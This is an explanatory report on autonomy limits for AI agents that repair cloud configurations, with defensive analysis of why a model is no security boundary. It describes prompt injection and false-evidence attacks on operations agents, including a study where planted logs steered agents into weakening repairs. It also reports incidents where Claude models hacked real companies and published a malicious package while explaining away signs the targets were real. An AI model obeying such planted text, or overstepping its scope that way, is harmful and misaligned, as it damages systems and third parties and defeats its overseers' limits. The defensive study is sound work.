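# How much autonomy to give AI tools that scan and repair cloud configurations

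## What AI tools do when they scan and repair cloud systems

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Customers control what they rent through settings that determine who can read a store of files, which machines accept connections from the internet, and what a program may do once it has logged in. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system less secure than its owner intends, and organisations use automatic scanners to look for them. Many now add AI tools built on language models, which explain what a scanner has found and draft a repair. Some of these tools also carry out the repair. On 25 August 2026, according to its *Document history*, AWS published instructions for letting its operations agent make changes in a customer's account.

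An organisation that adopts such a tool has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how far the tool may act without a person's involvement. Too little autonomy leaves known weaknesses open while repairs wait in a queue, but too much means one bad judgement can take down a working service.

### Settings, files and permissions

A cloud-native environment is software built from many short-lived, separately managed parts that run on rented computers. Engineers configure it through files and programming interfaces. The standard definition, in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Who we are*, gives as examples containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and microservices, which are small programs that each do one job. The foundation, an industry body, lists frequent, high-impact changes among the benefits, but these changes also mean that a security team's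 check of the settings may be out of date a month later.

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to change a cloud system. An engineer can click through the provider's web portal, type commands, call the provider's software library from a program, or write infrastructure as code. All four send the provider the same kinds of requests to read, create, update or destroy a resource, such as a machine, a database or a storage bucket. An AI tool that can send those requests with an engineer's credentials can therefore do whatever that engineer can do in the system.

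Infrastructure as code means describing in files what the cloud system should look like. The engineer edits a file, and a program such as Terraform compares it with the running system and sends the requests needed to make the system match. This saves a lot of work, but it also hides how drastic a change is. In an example from Yang and colleagues, another disk can be attached to a virtual machine while it runs, but switching the machine from the "standard" to the "spot" type, which takes an edit to a single attribute in the file, destroys it and builds a new one.

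Cloud settings also include permissions. In AWS, a policy is a document that allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under a condition. It takes effect when somebody attaches it to an identity, which may belong to a person or a program. Programs can authenticate with an access key, which works much like a user name and password. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which AWS defines as granting only the permissions that a task requires. For example, a machine that fetches its configuration from one storage bucket should be able to read that bucket but no others.

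### How a scanner produces a finding

Checkov is a scanner that reads infrastructure-as-code files without running them. It checks each resource against more than 750 predefined rules, some about a single setting and some about the connections between resources. When a resource breaks a rule, Checkov reports a finding.

Checkov's developers demonstrate a scan on a storage bucket, a named container for files. The bucket's access setting is first "private", and it passes all four checks: encryption, access logging, versioning (keeping old copies of files) and no public access. They then change the setting to "public-read", as an owner would to host a public website's images and pages. The fourth check now fails, and the report prints the offending lines. Finally, they add a comment to the configuration file saying that the bucket is a public static content host, and Checkov marks the check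 as skipped.

The bucket is as public in the last version as in the one that failed. The last version only adds a record of what the owner wants, which a scanner cannot work out from the setting. Owners don't have to give a reason for skipping a check, and Checkov does not assess the reasons they give. A sample file in its guide to suppressing checks skips one rule with the words "I don't care about Privilege Escalation". A finding shows that a setting breaks a rule, but whether the setting is a misconfiguration depends on what the owner intended.

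### What a language model adds

Automatic repair does not need a language model. AWS's Automated Security Response system starts a predefined response when the Security Hub service reports a known problem. The predefined response cannot take into account a comment in a file, or a ticket in which two teams agreed to make a bucket public.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, mostly about software failures rather than security. They report that these models can handle unstructured material such as logs, write scripts and call other tools, while earlier machine-learning systems mostly just sorted incidents or recommended solutions.

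The most modest use of AI in cloud security is to explain what an intruder could do, given a rule number and some lines of code. A tool can also link findings into an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that leads an intruder to something valuable. AWS gives the example of a vulnerable machine that is open to the internet and has access to storage with sensitive data. AWS Security Hub can already make such links from structured data, and a model can add links that appear only in prose, such as a note that two services share a password.

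Links between weaknesses affect the ranking of findings, since a chain of moderate weaknesses can matter more than a severe one on an isolated test machine. They also affect the choice of repair. AWS points out that fixing one of the weaknesses behind a combined finding can lower the severity of the whole, so a team can start with the least disruptive repair.

A repair, or remediation, is a change that removes the weakness described in a finding. AI models now routinely draft repairs. AWS (2026) announced a toolkit that lets customers use any AI assistant to write custom repairs for Automated Security Response, and said it cuts development time from weeks to hours. Another product, AWS Security Agent, repairs application code and delivers the edits as a downloadable file or as a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. Drafts can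 be wrong, at rates that vary with the task, but they have no effect until a person or an automated process applies them.

### The agent loop

Tools that apply repairs are often AI agents: programs in which a language model chooses tools, uses them, reads the results and continues until it judges the task done. Microsoft offers one for its Azure cloud, the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). Microsoft describes its loop in five steps:

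1. Diagnose the problem.
2. Identify an action.
3. Check permissions.
4. Execute the action, or propose it to a person.
5. Verify that it worked.

Microsoft's example starts with an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use in a web service. The agent queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed over two hours to 94%. It finds no recent software release and retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart resolved. It proposes a restart and lists this evidence. An engineer presses "Approve", the agent restarts the service, and a final query shows memory use at 42%.

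A script would respond to the same alert the same way every time, whereas the agent might restart the service one night and add capacity another, depending on what it found. That adaptability is the main reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every action the agent will choose. Microsoft therefore lets customers choose between a Review mode, where changes wait for approval, and an Autonomous mode, where they do not. It recommends Review for security alerts.

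The software company Figma has built its own security agents. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* describes a triage agent that receives each alert along with the discussion in the team's Slack channel. The agent searches past incidents and the audit logs of AWS, Google Cloud, GitHub and other systems. It can also open a pull request with a fix, which is a draft by default. Matthew Sullivan and Brad Girardeau, who described the system, found that memory contributed most to the agent's usefulness over time. They store past alerts, guidance on behaviour and learned database structures separately.

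Figma reports that its engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. Calls to the engineer on duty fell by 20% because the system lowered the severity of some alerts. These figures measure speed and workload but don't count alerts that the system downgraded by mistake. Such a mistake would be easy to miss because the agent doesn't change any cloud settings and nobody gets a call.

Figma did measure accuracy in a second system, which reviews code. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, its engineers hand-labelled the false alarms from eight weeks of pull requests and raised precision (the share of reported problems that are real) from 15% to 80%. On a test set of 66 real vulnerabilities, two AI coding tools running side by side together caught 75.8%.

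At Figma, people still review the work. At TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, the agent closes cases in the source system without human approval, but only for a narrow set of well-understood patterns.

### Six kinds of action

"Repair" covers actions with very different consequences, so a single level of autonomy for a whole tool would be too coarse. Cloud providers already sort actions for their own purposes. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* uses five classes: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. Looking up when an access key was last used counts as Read, and detaching a policy from an identity counts as Permissions management. A different division is more useful for AI tools, because AWS's Write class groups deleting a resource with creating or editing one, and no class covers work outside the cloud account, such as ranking findings.

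| Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|
| Read | Look up a bucket's settings, or the last use of an access key |
| Explain or rank | Describe the danger of a public bucket, or move it up the queue |
| Propose a change for review | Open a pull request that would make the bucket private |
| Apply a reversible change | Make the running bucket private and keep a note of the old setting |
| Change permissions or credentials | Narrow an access policy, or disable an access key |
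| Delete | Remove the bucket and the files in it |

The limit on what a tool may do unchecked is a trust boundary in the looser sense of the term. The stricter sense concerns checks on data and requests as they pass between parts of a system.

Microsoft and AWS restrict their agents in some similar ways. Microsoft's agent reads freely, waits for approval before writing when it is in Review mode, and never deletes. Microsoft also blocks every command for Key Vault, Azure's store of secrets, even read-only ones, because any secret that enters the agent's output is exposed. AWS's agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that, even after approval, AWS's agent will not delete resources or alter permissions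 boundaries, which limit what an identity may do and are off-limits because they also constrain the agent.

Microsoft and AWS treat permission changes differently. Microsoft lists assigning a new role to an identity among the ordinary write commands, alongside restarting an application. AWS's ready-made policy for its agent leaves out nearly all of the identity service's actions. A new role can change what someone can do across many applications, while a restart affects only one.

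### Three findings

Most security repairs take access away from someone, and they can easily remove the wrong access. In a test of AWS's agent, Takayama deleted the network rule that let an application reach its database, and connections failed. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because AWS had not included that operation in the agent's supported actions. A security repair that removed the same rule by mistake would have caused the same outage. Three findings show how hard it can be to tell which access should be removed.

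A scanner reports that anyone on the internet can read a storage bucket. The bucket may hold a website's images, as in Checkov's example, or customer records that somebody exposed by accident. A tool that makes the website's bucket private breaks pages for every visitor until someone changes the setting back. If the customer records stay public, strangers can copy them, and closing the bucket afterwards does not retrieve the copies. The setting is identical in both cases, so a tool has to check the files, the access logs, or a comment the owner left to tell them apart.

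A scanner reports a broad access policy, one that grants rights over every resource, with an asterisk standing for "every resource" in AWS. Checkov has a rule against policies that give full administrative privileges, and an intruder who took over an identity with such a policy could do nearly anything in the account. But an asterisk may be harmless or unavoidable. In an AWS sample policy, one statement with an asterisk lets users change a password, and in practice they can change only their own. Some actions accept no narrower resource, as Policy Sentry's *IAM Policies* explains for creating a custom key store.

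The obvious repair is to narrow the policy to the permissions the identity uses. AWS's *Tag Editor identity-based policy examples* warns that the console and programming commands won't work as intended if an identity has less than the minimum permissions. The failure may also come months later. A tool that removes every permission unused for three months will break a job that runs once a year, and by then few people will connect the failure with the repair.

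A scanner may find an access key in a file that outsiders could have seen. If an intruder has the key, they can use all its permissions until it is disabled. AWS now offers automatic response to compromised credentials, with what it calls "minimal manual triage". But if a live service also depends on the key, for instance to take payments, disabling the key stops that service at its next request.

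The natural check is when someone last used the key. A key unused for a year is probably safe to disable. A key used five minutes ago is harder to judge, because the payment service, the intruder, or both could be using it. Recent use makes a quick repair more urgent but also more likely to cause an outage.

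## What a trust boundary is, and why the model cannot serve as one

An AI tool has to read access logs, comments and tickets to judge whether a bucket should be public or who last used a leaked key. Strangers write some of that text, and a few may want the tool to reach the wrong answer. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the point where such material enters a system. They expect something to check the material there, and a language model is a poor choice for that job.

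### Two meanings of the term

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so something has to check them. Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a guidance page on threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), gives firewalls, connections to outside services and administrator-only areas as examples. Engineers draw the boundaries as dotted lines on a diagram of data flows, then look at what checks each flow that crosses a line. In an online shop, one boundary lies between the customer's browser and the shop's server. The server has to check the price in every order, even if the web page has already done so, because customers can alter anything that runs in their own browsers.

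Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, researched the history of the term "trust boundary" for the Shostack + Friends Blog. The textbook *Writing Secure Code* did not mention trust boundaries in 2002 but defined them in its 2003 edition, with a diagram that highlights the "chokepoint". The chokepoint matters because a check protects a system only if nothing can bypass it.

Organisations that adopt AI tools also use "trust boundary" more loosely, to mean the limit of what a tool may do unchecked. A company might decide that its agent may restart services but never delete a storage bucket. Writing down such a policy is sensible, but doing so doesn't add a check to enforce it.

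People who confuse the two meanings can end up with less protection than they think. The model processes a rule in its standing instructions as it does any other text. If a rule against deleting buckets exists only there, and the agent's credentials still permit deletion, nothing would stop a deletion. A manager who reads that deleting buckets is "outside the agent's trust boundary" may well assume that deletion is blocked.

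Security rules for agents often exist only as instructions to the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of rule files, the standing instructions that an agent loads before it starts work. The study found that the software around the model had no matching control for 84–96% of the security rules in those files. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agent cards, which document an agent's duties and limits but do not enforce them. Its definition of a level of autonomy leaves out instructions to the model and covers only the tools an agent can read with, the tools it can write with, and the gates it cannot bypass.

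### Why an outsider may be able to steer an agent

"The model is not a security boundary," writes Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a framework for securing AI agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. To do its job, the agent reads logs, labels and tickets.
2. Outsiders can write some of that text.
3. A language model does not reliably tell instructions from data.
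4. An outsider may therefore be able to choose the agent's actions, which the agent then carries out with its own permissions.

Agents clearly read such text, since their ability to do so is the main reason to use them instead of a script. An organisation could restrict its agent to settings and numbers, but the agent would then be much less useful.

Outsiders can write some of the text in the logs, even though the cloud provider produces them. As *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out, the provider copies parts of each entry from the request it received. Whoever requests a file chooses the file name in the request, and the visitor's software supplies the line that describes the browser. The provider should record both exactly, because investigators need them. An agent checking whether strangers are fetching website images or customer records from a public bucket would consult these logs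 and find text that those strangers wrote. Outsiders can't write every field, because the provider supplies some itself, such as the time and the error code.

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows someone else's instructions. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models have no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC author as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a short piece of text. Developers can train a model to give its instructions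 priority, or mark which text is data, but the model still predicts the next token from a single run of text.

The NCSC therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they are not authorised to do themselves. Suppose a contractor cannot read the payroll files but can file a ticket, and the agent that handles tickets can read everything. A cleverly worded ticket might get the agent to give the contractor the payroll files. The contractor would not have to break into anything, and the log would show only an authorised agent reading a file.

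### An experiment with misleading logs

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, reports the most direct test of the argument. (AIOps is short for AI in IT operations.) The researchers set up a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service as demonstration applications, and had AI agents investigate errors in them. The agents could read logs and other monitoring data and run commands.

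The researchers then acted as an outside attacker with no inside knowledge or special access. They used the applications' public interfaces to insert text into the monitoring data. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggested a repair that would weaken the system, such as returning to a software version with known flaws. They tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the planted repair.

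The attack succeeded in 96% of trials against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1, an average of 90%. A third model scored the trials, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

They also tried ten stock prompt injections, which openly order the model to do something else. None worked, and in just over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. False evidence did mislead the models, because it left their task unchanged and made a harmful action look like a good way to complete it. The premise about instructions and data therefore needs to be broader, since a model can also fail to tell true data from planted data. Detectors that look for stray instructions are a weak defence against false evidence, and several commercial and academic ones missed the planted text.

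Agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one case, an agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not known, and included it in its diagnosis. An engineer reading that diagnosis would see accurate details about their own system next to the attacker's conclusion.

One defence stopped every attack. Before using the agent, a team sends harmless marker text through the application's public interfaces and records where it appears in the monitoring data. From then on, a filter replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, so a user name becomes "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, which lets the agent see that one user caused forty errors without reading anything the user wrote. Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents did their ordinary work about as well with the filter on.

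The filter works only on the fields the team has found, and it does not protect against a tampered tool or text from other sources. It also depends on the agent having little need for outsiders' text. This is usually true when a service has crashed, but less true of the public bucket, where the agent needs to know whether strangers are requesting "logo.png" or "customers.csv". The agent could still compare requests with the bucket's own list of files, provided that only trusted people can add files to the bucket.

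### Whether better models answer the argument

Both models in the experiment are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newer one did better. A reader could reasonably expect current models to do better still, and conclude that the problem is disappearing.

Even a low failure rate is hard to rely on when an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Repeated attempts are easy, since writing a line into a log takes almost no effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against a model, *p* is 0.001, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

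The formula is only a rough guide. Attempts are not really independent, because a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones, and failed attempts may set off an alarm. But an attacker can rehearse against the same model in private and use only what worked. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 Black Hat slide deck by David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group, calls filters and similar safeguards "statistical measures" and recommends them only as extra protection behind firmer controls.

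Planted evidence can fool engineers too, so companies that let them change production systems also limit what each engineer's account can do. Making a model more resistant to prompt injection is still useful because it reduces the number of attacks that the other limits have to stop. It may be enough where the worst possible action is small and easy to reverse. For anything worse, the NCSC advises reducing the impact of a successful injection, and considering not using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

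### Limits that hold when the model is misled

Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, is for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software that runs containers across many machines. It assumes that an attacker who gets text in front of the agent controls every tool the agent picks from then on and every value it passes to that tool. The threat model also includes tampered tools, harmful code that the agent writes, employees who use the agent to exceed their own permissions, and errors that involve no attacker. Podala Narasimha trusts Kubernetes itself, the programs that check requests, and the service that verifies identities, but not the model or anything it reads or writes.

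The framework has seven layers: identity, permissions, isolation of code that the agent writes, network limits, checks on tool calls, protection of secrets, and detection. In one worked example, an attacker who controls a program in a payments system uses a log line to instruct any agent that reads it to reduce the checkout service to zero running copies, which would stop customers from paying. Several limits are meant to prevent the log line from causing that shutdown.

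The agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's login or other program's account, so its permissions can be narrower than anyone else's and the logs show which actions it took. If it misbehaves, the security team can cut it off without locking out anyone else. Sreenivasulu Gajula, an engineer at Fidelity whom Martin Cooper interviewed for BCS, the British professional body for IT, recommends a separate identity for each agent and each use. Gajula's experience is with conventional financial software, where this practice is long established.

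That identity has read-only access unless someone grants it more. Podala Narasimha also withholds some permissions that look modest but can be used to gain broader ones, such as reading stored secrets, running commands inside a container and editing the permission rules. An agent with only these default permissions could read the attacker's log line but could not change the checkout.

When the agent works for a particular person, it can do only what that person could do. The agent presents credentials that name both of them, and a tool accepts an action only if both have permission for it. This blocks the contractor's payroll request, because the contractor doesn't have access to the payroll. It doesn't help when an automatic alert starts the job, because there is no person whose permissions could limit the agent's.

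A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools that checks each tool call before it goes through. It checks the values in the call as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can help a busy service by raising its number of copies from four to six or shut it down by setting that number to zero. In the framework's sample policy, the gateway lets the agent read within its assigned areas and open pull requests in approved places. It holds disruptive changes to production until a person approves them, and it blocks any call that would reduce the number of copies to zero.

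The attacker's request should fail at the gateway. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent has obtained a credential that bypasses it, the request reaches Kubernetes, which can run its own check.

### One admission rule in plain words

An admission rule is a condition that Kubernetes tests before it accepts a change. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid changing the number of copies, but they can't allow every number except zero. An admission rule can. Podala Narasimha's sample rule covers any request from an agent's identity to create, change or delete one of the main kinds of running program. Kubernetes accepts the request only if all of these are true:

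- The program is outside the areas that Kubernetes reserves for itself and outside the area where the agents run.
- The request is not a deletion.
- The request does not set the number of copies to zero.

If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the rule for some reason, it refuses the request. Applied to the checkout service, the rule gives these results:

| Agent's request | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
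| Increase from 4 copies to 6 | Accepted |
| Reduce to 0 copies | Refused |
| Delete the service | Refused |
| Reduce from 40 copies to 1 | Accepted |
| Return to an old software version with known flaws | Accepted |

The last two requests could do serious damage. A single copy may fail under the load that forty were handling, and returning to a flawed version was the most successful planted repair in the experiment with misleading logs. The rule itself stops only the harms its author anticipated, but in the full framework a person would still see both requests, because the gateway holds the cut in copies for approval and the agent can change the version only by opening a pull request.

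A rule that restricts agents by name depends on the name on the request. Kubernetes can let an agent act under the requester's name, which is one way to limit the agent to that person's permissions. The request then carries the person's name, so a rule written for agents' names no longer applies. A team that uses both limits has to write the rule so that it covers these requests too.

To prevent data theft, the framework restricts the agent's outbound traffic to the gateway, the model it runs on and DNS. If an attacker persuades the agent to send customer records to an outside website, the agent has no route to that site. On AWS's managed Kubernetes, customers must add other software to filter traffic by website name, while Microsoft's and Google's versions offer this filtering themselves.

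Podala Narasimha has not measured how many attacks get through these layers or how much delay they add. The case for them rests on reasoning about what each one would stop. That reasoning is fairly strong, because separate identities, narrow permissions and blocked traffic already protect systems that don't use AI. But each extra layer adds rules to maintain, and two rules can contradict each other without anyone noticing.

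### Why read-only access can still do harm

A read-only agent can still reveal sensitive information, which is why Microsoft keeps its agent out of Azure's store of secrets. Podala Narasimha adopts a more general warning, popularised by the developer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires a combination of untrusted text, access to something sensitive, and a way to send information out or change something. Removing any one of these limits the damage. A read-only agent that investigates public buckets has at least the first two, so the risk depends heavily on whether it can reach the internet.

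Whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, so data can still leave when other outbound traffic is blocked. Podala Narasimha therefore keeps passwords and keys out of the model's input. The tools hold them and use them on the agent's behalf.

A read-only agent can also do harm by being wrong. Someone who wants a bucket of customer records to stay public only has to persuade the agent that the bucket belongs to a website. An engineer who trusts the agent's explanation may then close the finding. Permissions don't prevent this, because the agent does only what it is allowed to do.

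Brauchler would not let a model that takes in untrusted text read sensitive resources. Taken literally, this would rule out most security agents, whose job is to compare a company's private settings with what strangers have been doing. A workable version splits the job between two agents. One reads the untrusted logs and has very little access, and the other plans the actions and sees only a structured summary. This makes it much harder for a planted instruction to reach the planning agent, but the summary can still contain planted false information, the kind of attack that worked against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

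### A stated boundary and an open network

In 2026 a series of accidents showed what can go wrong when a boundary exists only in the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them with hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could search. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the machines could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises.

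Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with the same name and broke into that company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning at some point that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

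Anthropic at first mostly blamed the set-up, since the models had been told something false and had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. Its assessment of 9 September 2026 was harsher on the models. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and out of context, the model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly stated this in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that got in the way of the task and had pursued the task recklessly.

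In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A written rule at the start of a long repair job may become less effective in the same way, whereas a missing permission restricts the tool equally at every step.

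Anthropic has since changed how it states boundaries. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends instructions ("You should not access the internet") over claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model has a reason to treat any real system it reaches as simulated. The instruction makes sense whether or not the network is open, though the model can still ignore it. Anthropic's other changes do not depend on the model's cooperation. Exercises now run without internet access by default, someone must verify this before each one, and a monitor blocks attempts to break out.

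Enforced boundaries can also fail. Anthropic looked for these incidents because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The Claude models faced no such barrier, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. It still wants models that behave well when isolation fails, and its newer models do this better but not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

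These models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a tool that repairs cloud settings would behave. But the same underlying mistake could easily happen with a repair tool. For example, someone might tell a repair agent that it is in a test account, where it can delete anything, but accidentally give it credentials for the live account. If the prompt is the only boundary, the customer records are safe only if the agent notices the mistake and stops. The deletion will fail regardless of the prompt if the agent's identity has no permission to delete anything in the live account.

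## Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what a tool is technically able to do, given its model and the software functions it can call. Authority is which actions it may take, and on which resources. Autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person's involvement. Organisations can change these three properties separately. For example, an agent without permission to delete resources may be as skilled as one that has it, and may or may not need approval for other actions.

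An enforced limit on authority also makes an action impossible, so capability here means what the tool could do if nobody restricted its permissions.

### Changing one property at a time

Suppose an agent looks for public storage buckets in a company's test account and makes them private once an engineer approves. If the company switches to a better model, the agent becomes more capable and will more often tell website images from customer records, but it has the same permissions and still needs approval. If the company instead extends those permissions to the live account, the agent gains authority, while its capability stays the same and an engineer still has to approve every change. If the company only removes the approval step, the agent gains autonomy because it can make the same changes without waiting for an engineer.

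Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has separate controls for authority and autonomy. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers choose which groups of resources the agent can reach and whether it gets "Reader" or "Privileged" permissions there. They also choose between Review and Autonomous mode for each type of incident or scheduled task. An agent with Reader permissions can investigate by itself in Autonomous mode, but to restart a service it has to ask an administrator to lend it their permissions for that one operation.

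A tool can also have very little authority and a lot of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but does large numbers of sums with nobody watching. The paper calls the range of things an agent can do its "agency", and AWS uses the same word for roughly what this report calls authority.

The distinction is useful when something goes wrong, because each property has a different fix. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from a non-profit that catalogues software risks, describes an assistant that summarises a person's email. A malicious message tricks it into forwarding private mail to an attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a mail plug-in that couldn't send messages, by giving the assistant read-only permission, or by requiring the user to press "send"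 on every message. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

It makes sense to remove functions and permissions the tool doesn't need before deciding how much autonomy it should have over the rest. Removing them has almost no downside, while an approval step takes someone's time whenever the tool acts.

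### Capability as a ceiling

A skilled employee may still need a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply the same idea to AI systems there in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They grade each system separately on what it can do and what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C1–C5) | Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | People do the work and call the tool for single tasks |
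| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | The tool recommends, and people decide and act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that someone has defined | The tool acts under supervision |
| 4 | Completes open-ended work from a goal | People set goals and limits but don't supervise each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | People set policies, and the tool makes the decisions |

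The capability level sets a ceiling, so a C3 system can have at most A3. The company then works downwards:

1. Assess the system's capability level.
2. Start from the allowed level with the same number.
3. Judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure.
4. If the risk is too high, go down one level and judge again.
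5. If it is still too high at A1, redesign the system before using it.

The company settles on the highest level, at or below the ceiling, whose risk it accepts. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to fall between A1 and A3.

One system already in use repairs data gaps in a platform that collects live sensor data from drilling. When an employee asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is C3 by itself, but the whole system is C4 because together the agents can break a goal into steps and carry them out.

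ExxonMobil runs this C4 system at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt the systems that use the data, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing power. A person therefore monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The company was comfortable letting the system act because people can check its output against the original data, each agent reasons in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out, would also have been workable. The company would not accept A4 for a platform that production depends on.

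A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, so it only advises. Its conclusions are hard to check against any independent record, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the data system's repairs failed or a supervisor stepped in, so the cases show how ExxonMobil reasoned but not whether A3 was the right choice. The hardest step, judging whether a risk is acceptable, relies on questionnaires the company already had, and another organisation would need its own. Working down from the ceiling also favours autonomy, because the process stops at the first acceptable level even if a lower one would do the job nearly as well.

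The ceiling is also too low for some simple tools, because capability matters most when a tool has to exercise judgement. A fixed script that closes every public bucket in an empty test account has almost no capability, so the ceiling would limit it to A1, even though it could safely run unattended all night. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table.

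### What other scales measure

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who advises the agent, an approver who signs off on important actions, and an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off.

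*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) ranks security tools from 0 to 5, mainly by which of four jobs they can do themselves: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and repairing them. A Level 2 tool only plans, while a Level 4 tool does all four jobs but still needs human oversight. A Level 5 tool would need no oversight under any conditions.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from AWS, sorts AI agents into four scopes. Scope 1 agents only read, and Scope 2 agents need approval for every change. Scope 3 agents make changes on their own after a person starts them, and Scope 4 agents also start on their own.

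These scales can rank the same tool very differently. Imagine an agent that an engineer asks to check a cloud account. It plans the check, scans the buckets, tests whether a stranger could download the files, and prepares repairs that are easy to reverse. In one version, every repair waits for the engineer's approval. In another, the agent applies repairs itself and the engineer can only watch or switch it off. The published definitions give these results:

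| Scale | What rises with the level | Waits for approval | Repairs unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | Freedom the organisation allows | A3 of 5 | A3 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's distance from the work | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Jobs the tool can do itself | 4 (scale of 0 to 5) | 4 (scale of 0 to 5) |
| AWS | Permitted actions and independence together | Scope 2 of 4 | Scope 3 of 4 |

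The version that waits for approval ranks near the top of one scale but in the lower half of another, so a buyer learns very little from hearing only that a tool is "level 4".

Two of the scales give the same level to a tool that waits for approval and one that doesn't. Mayoral-Vilches's scale mostly measures capability, which approval doesn't change. ExxonMobil's level A3 covers actions that a person approves, actions that people can reverse, and actions with some other safeguard. A3 is too broad for cloud teams, whose main decision is often whether a change must wait for approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts tools that act only after approval at one level and tools that act alone within set limits at the next.

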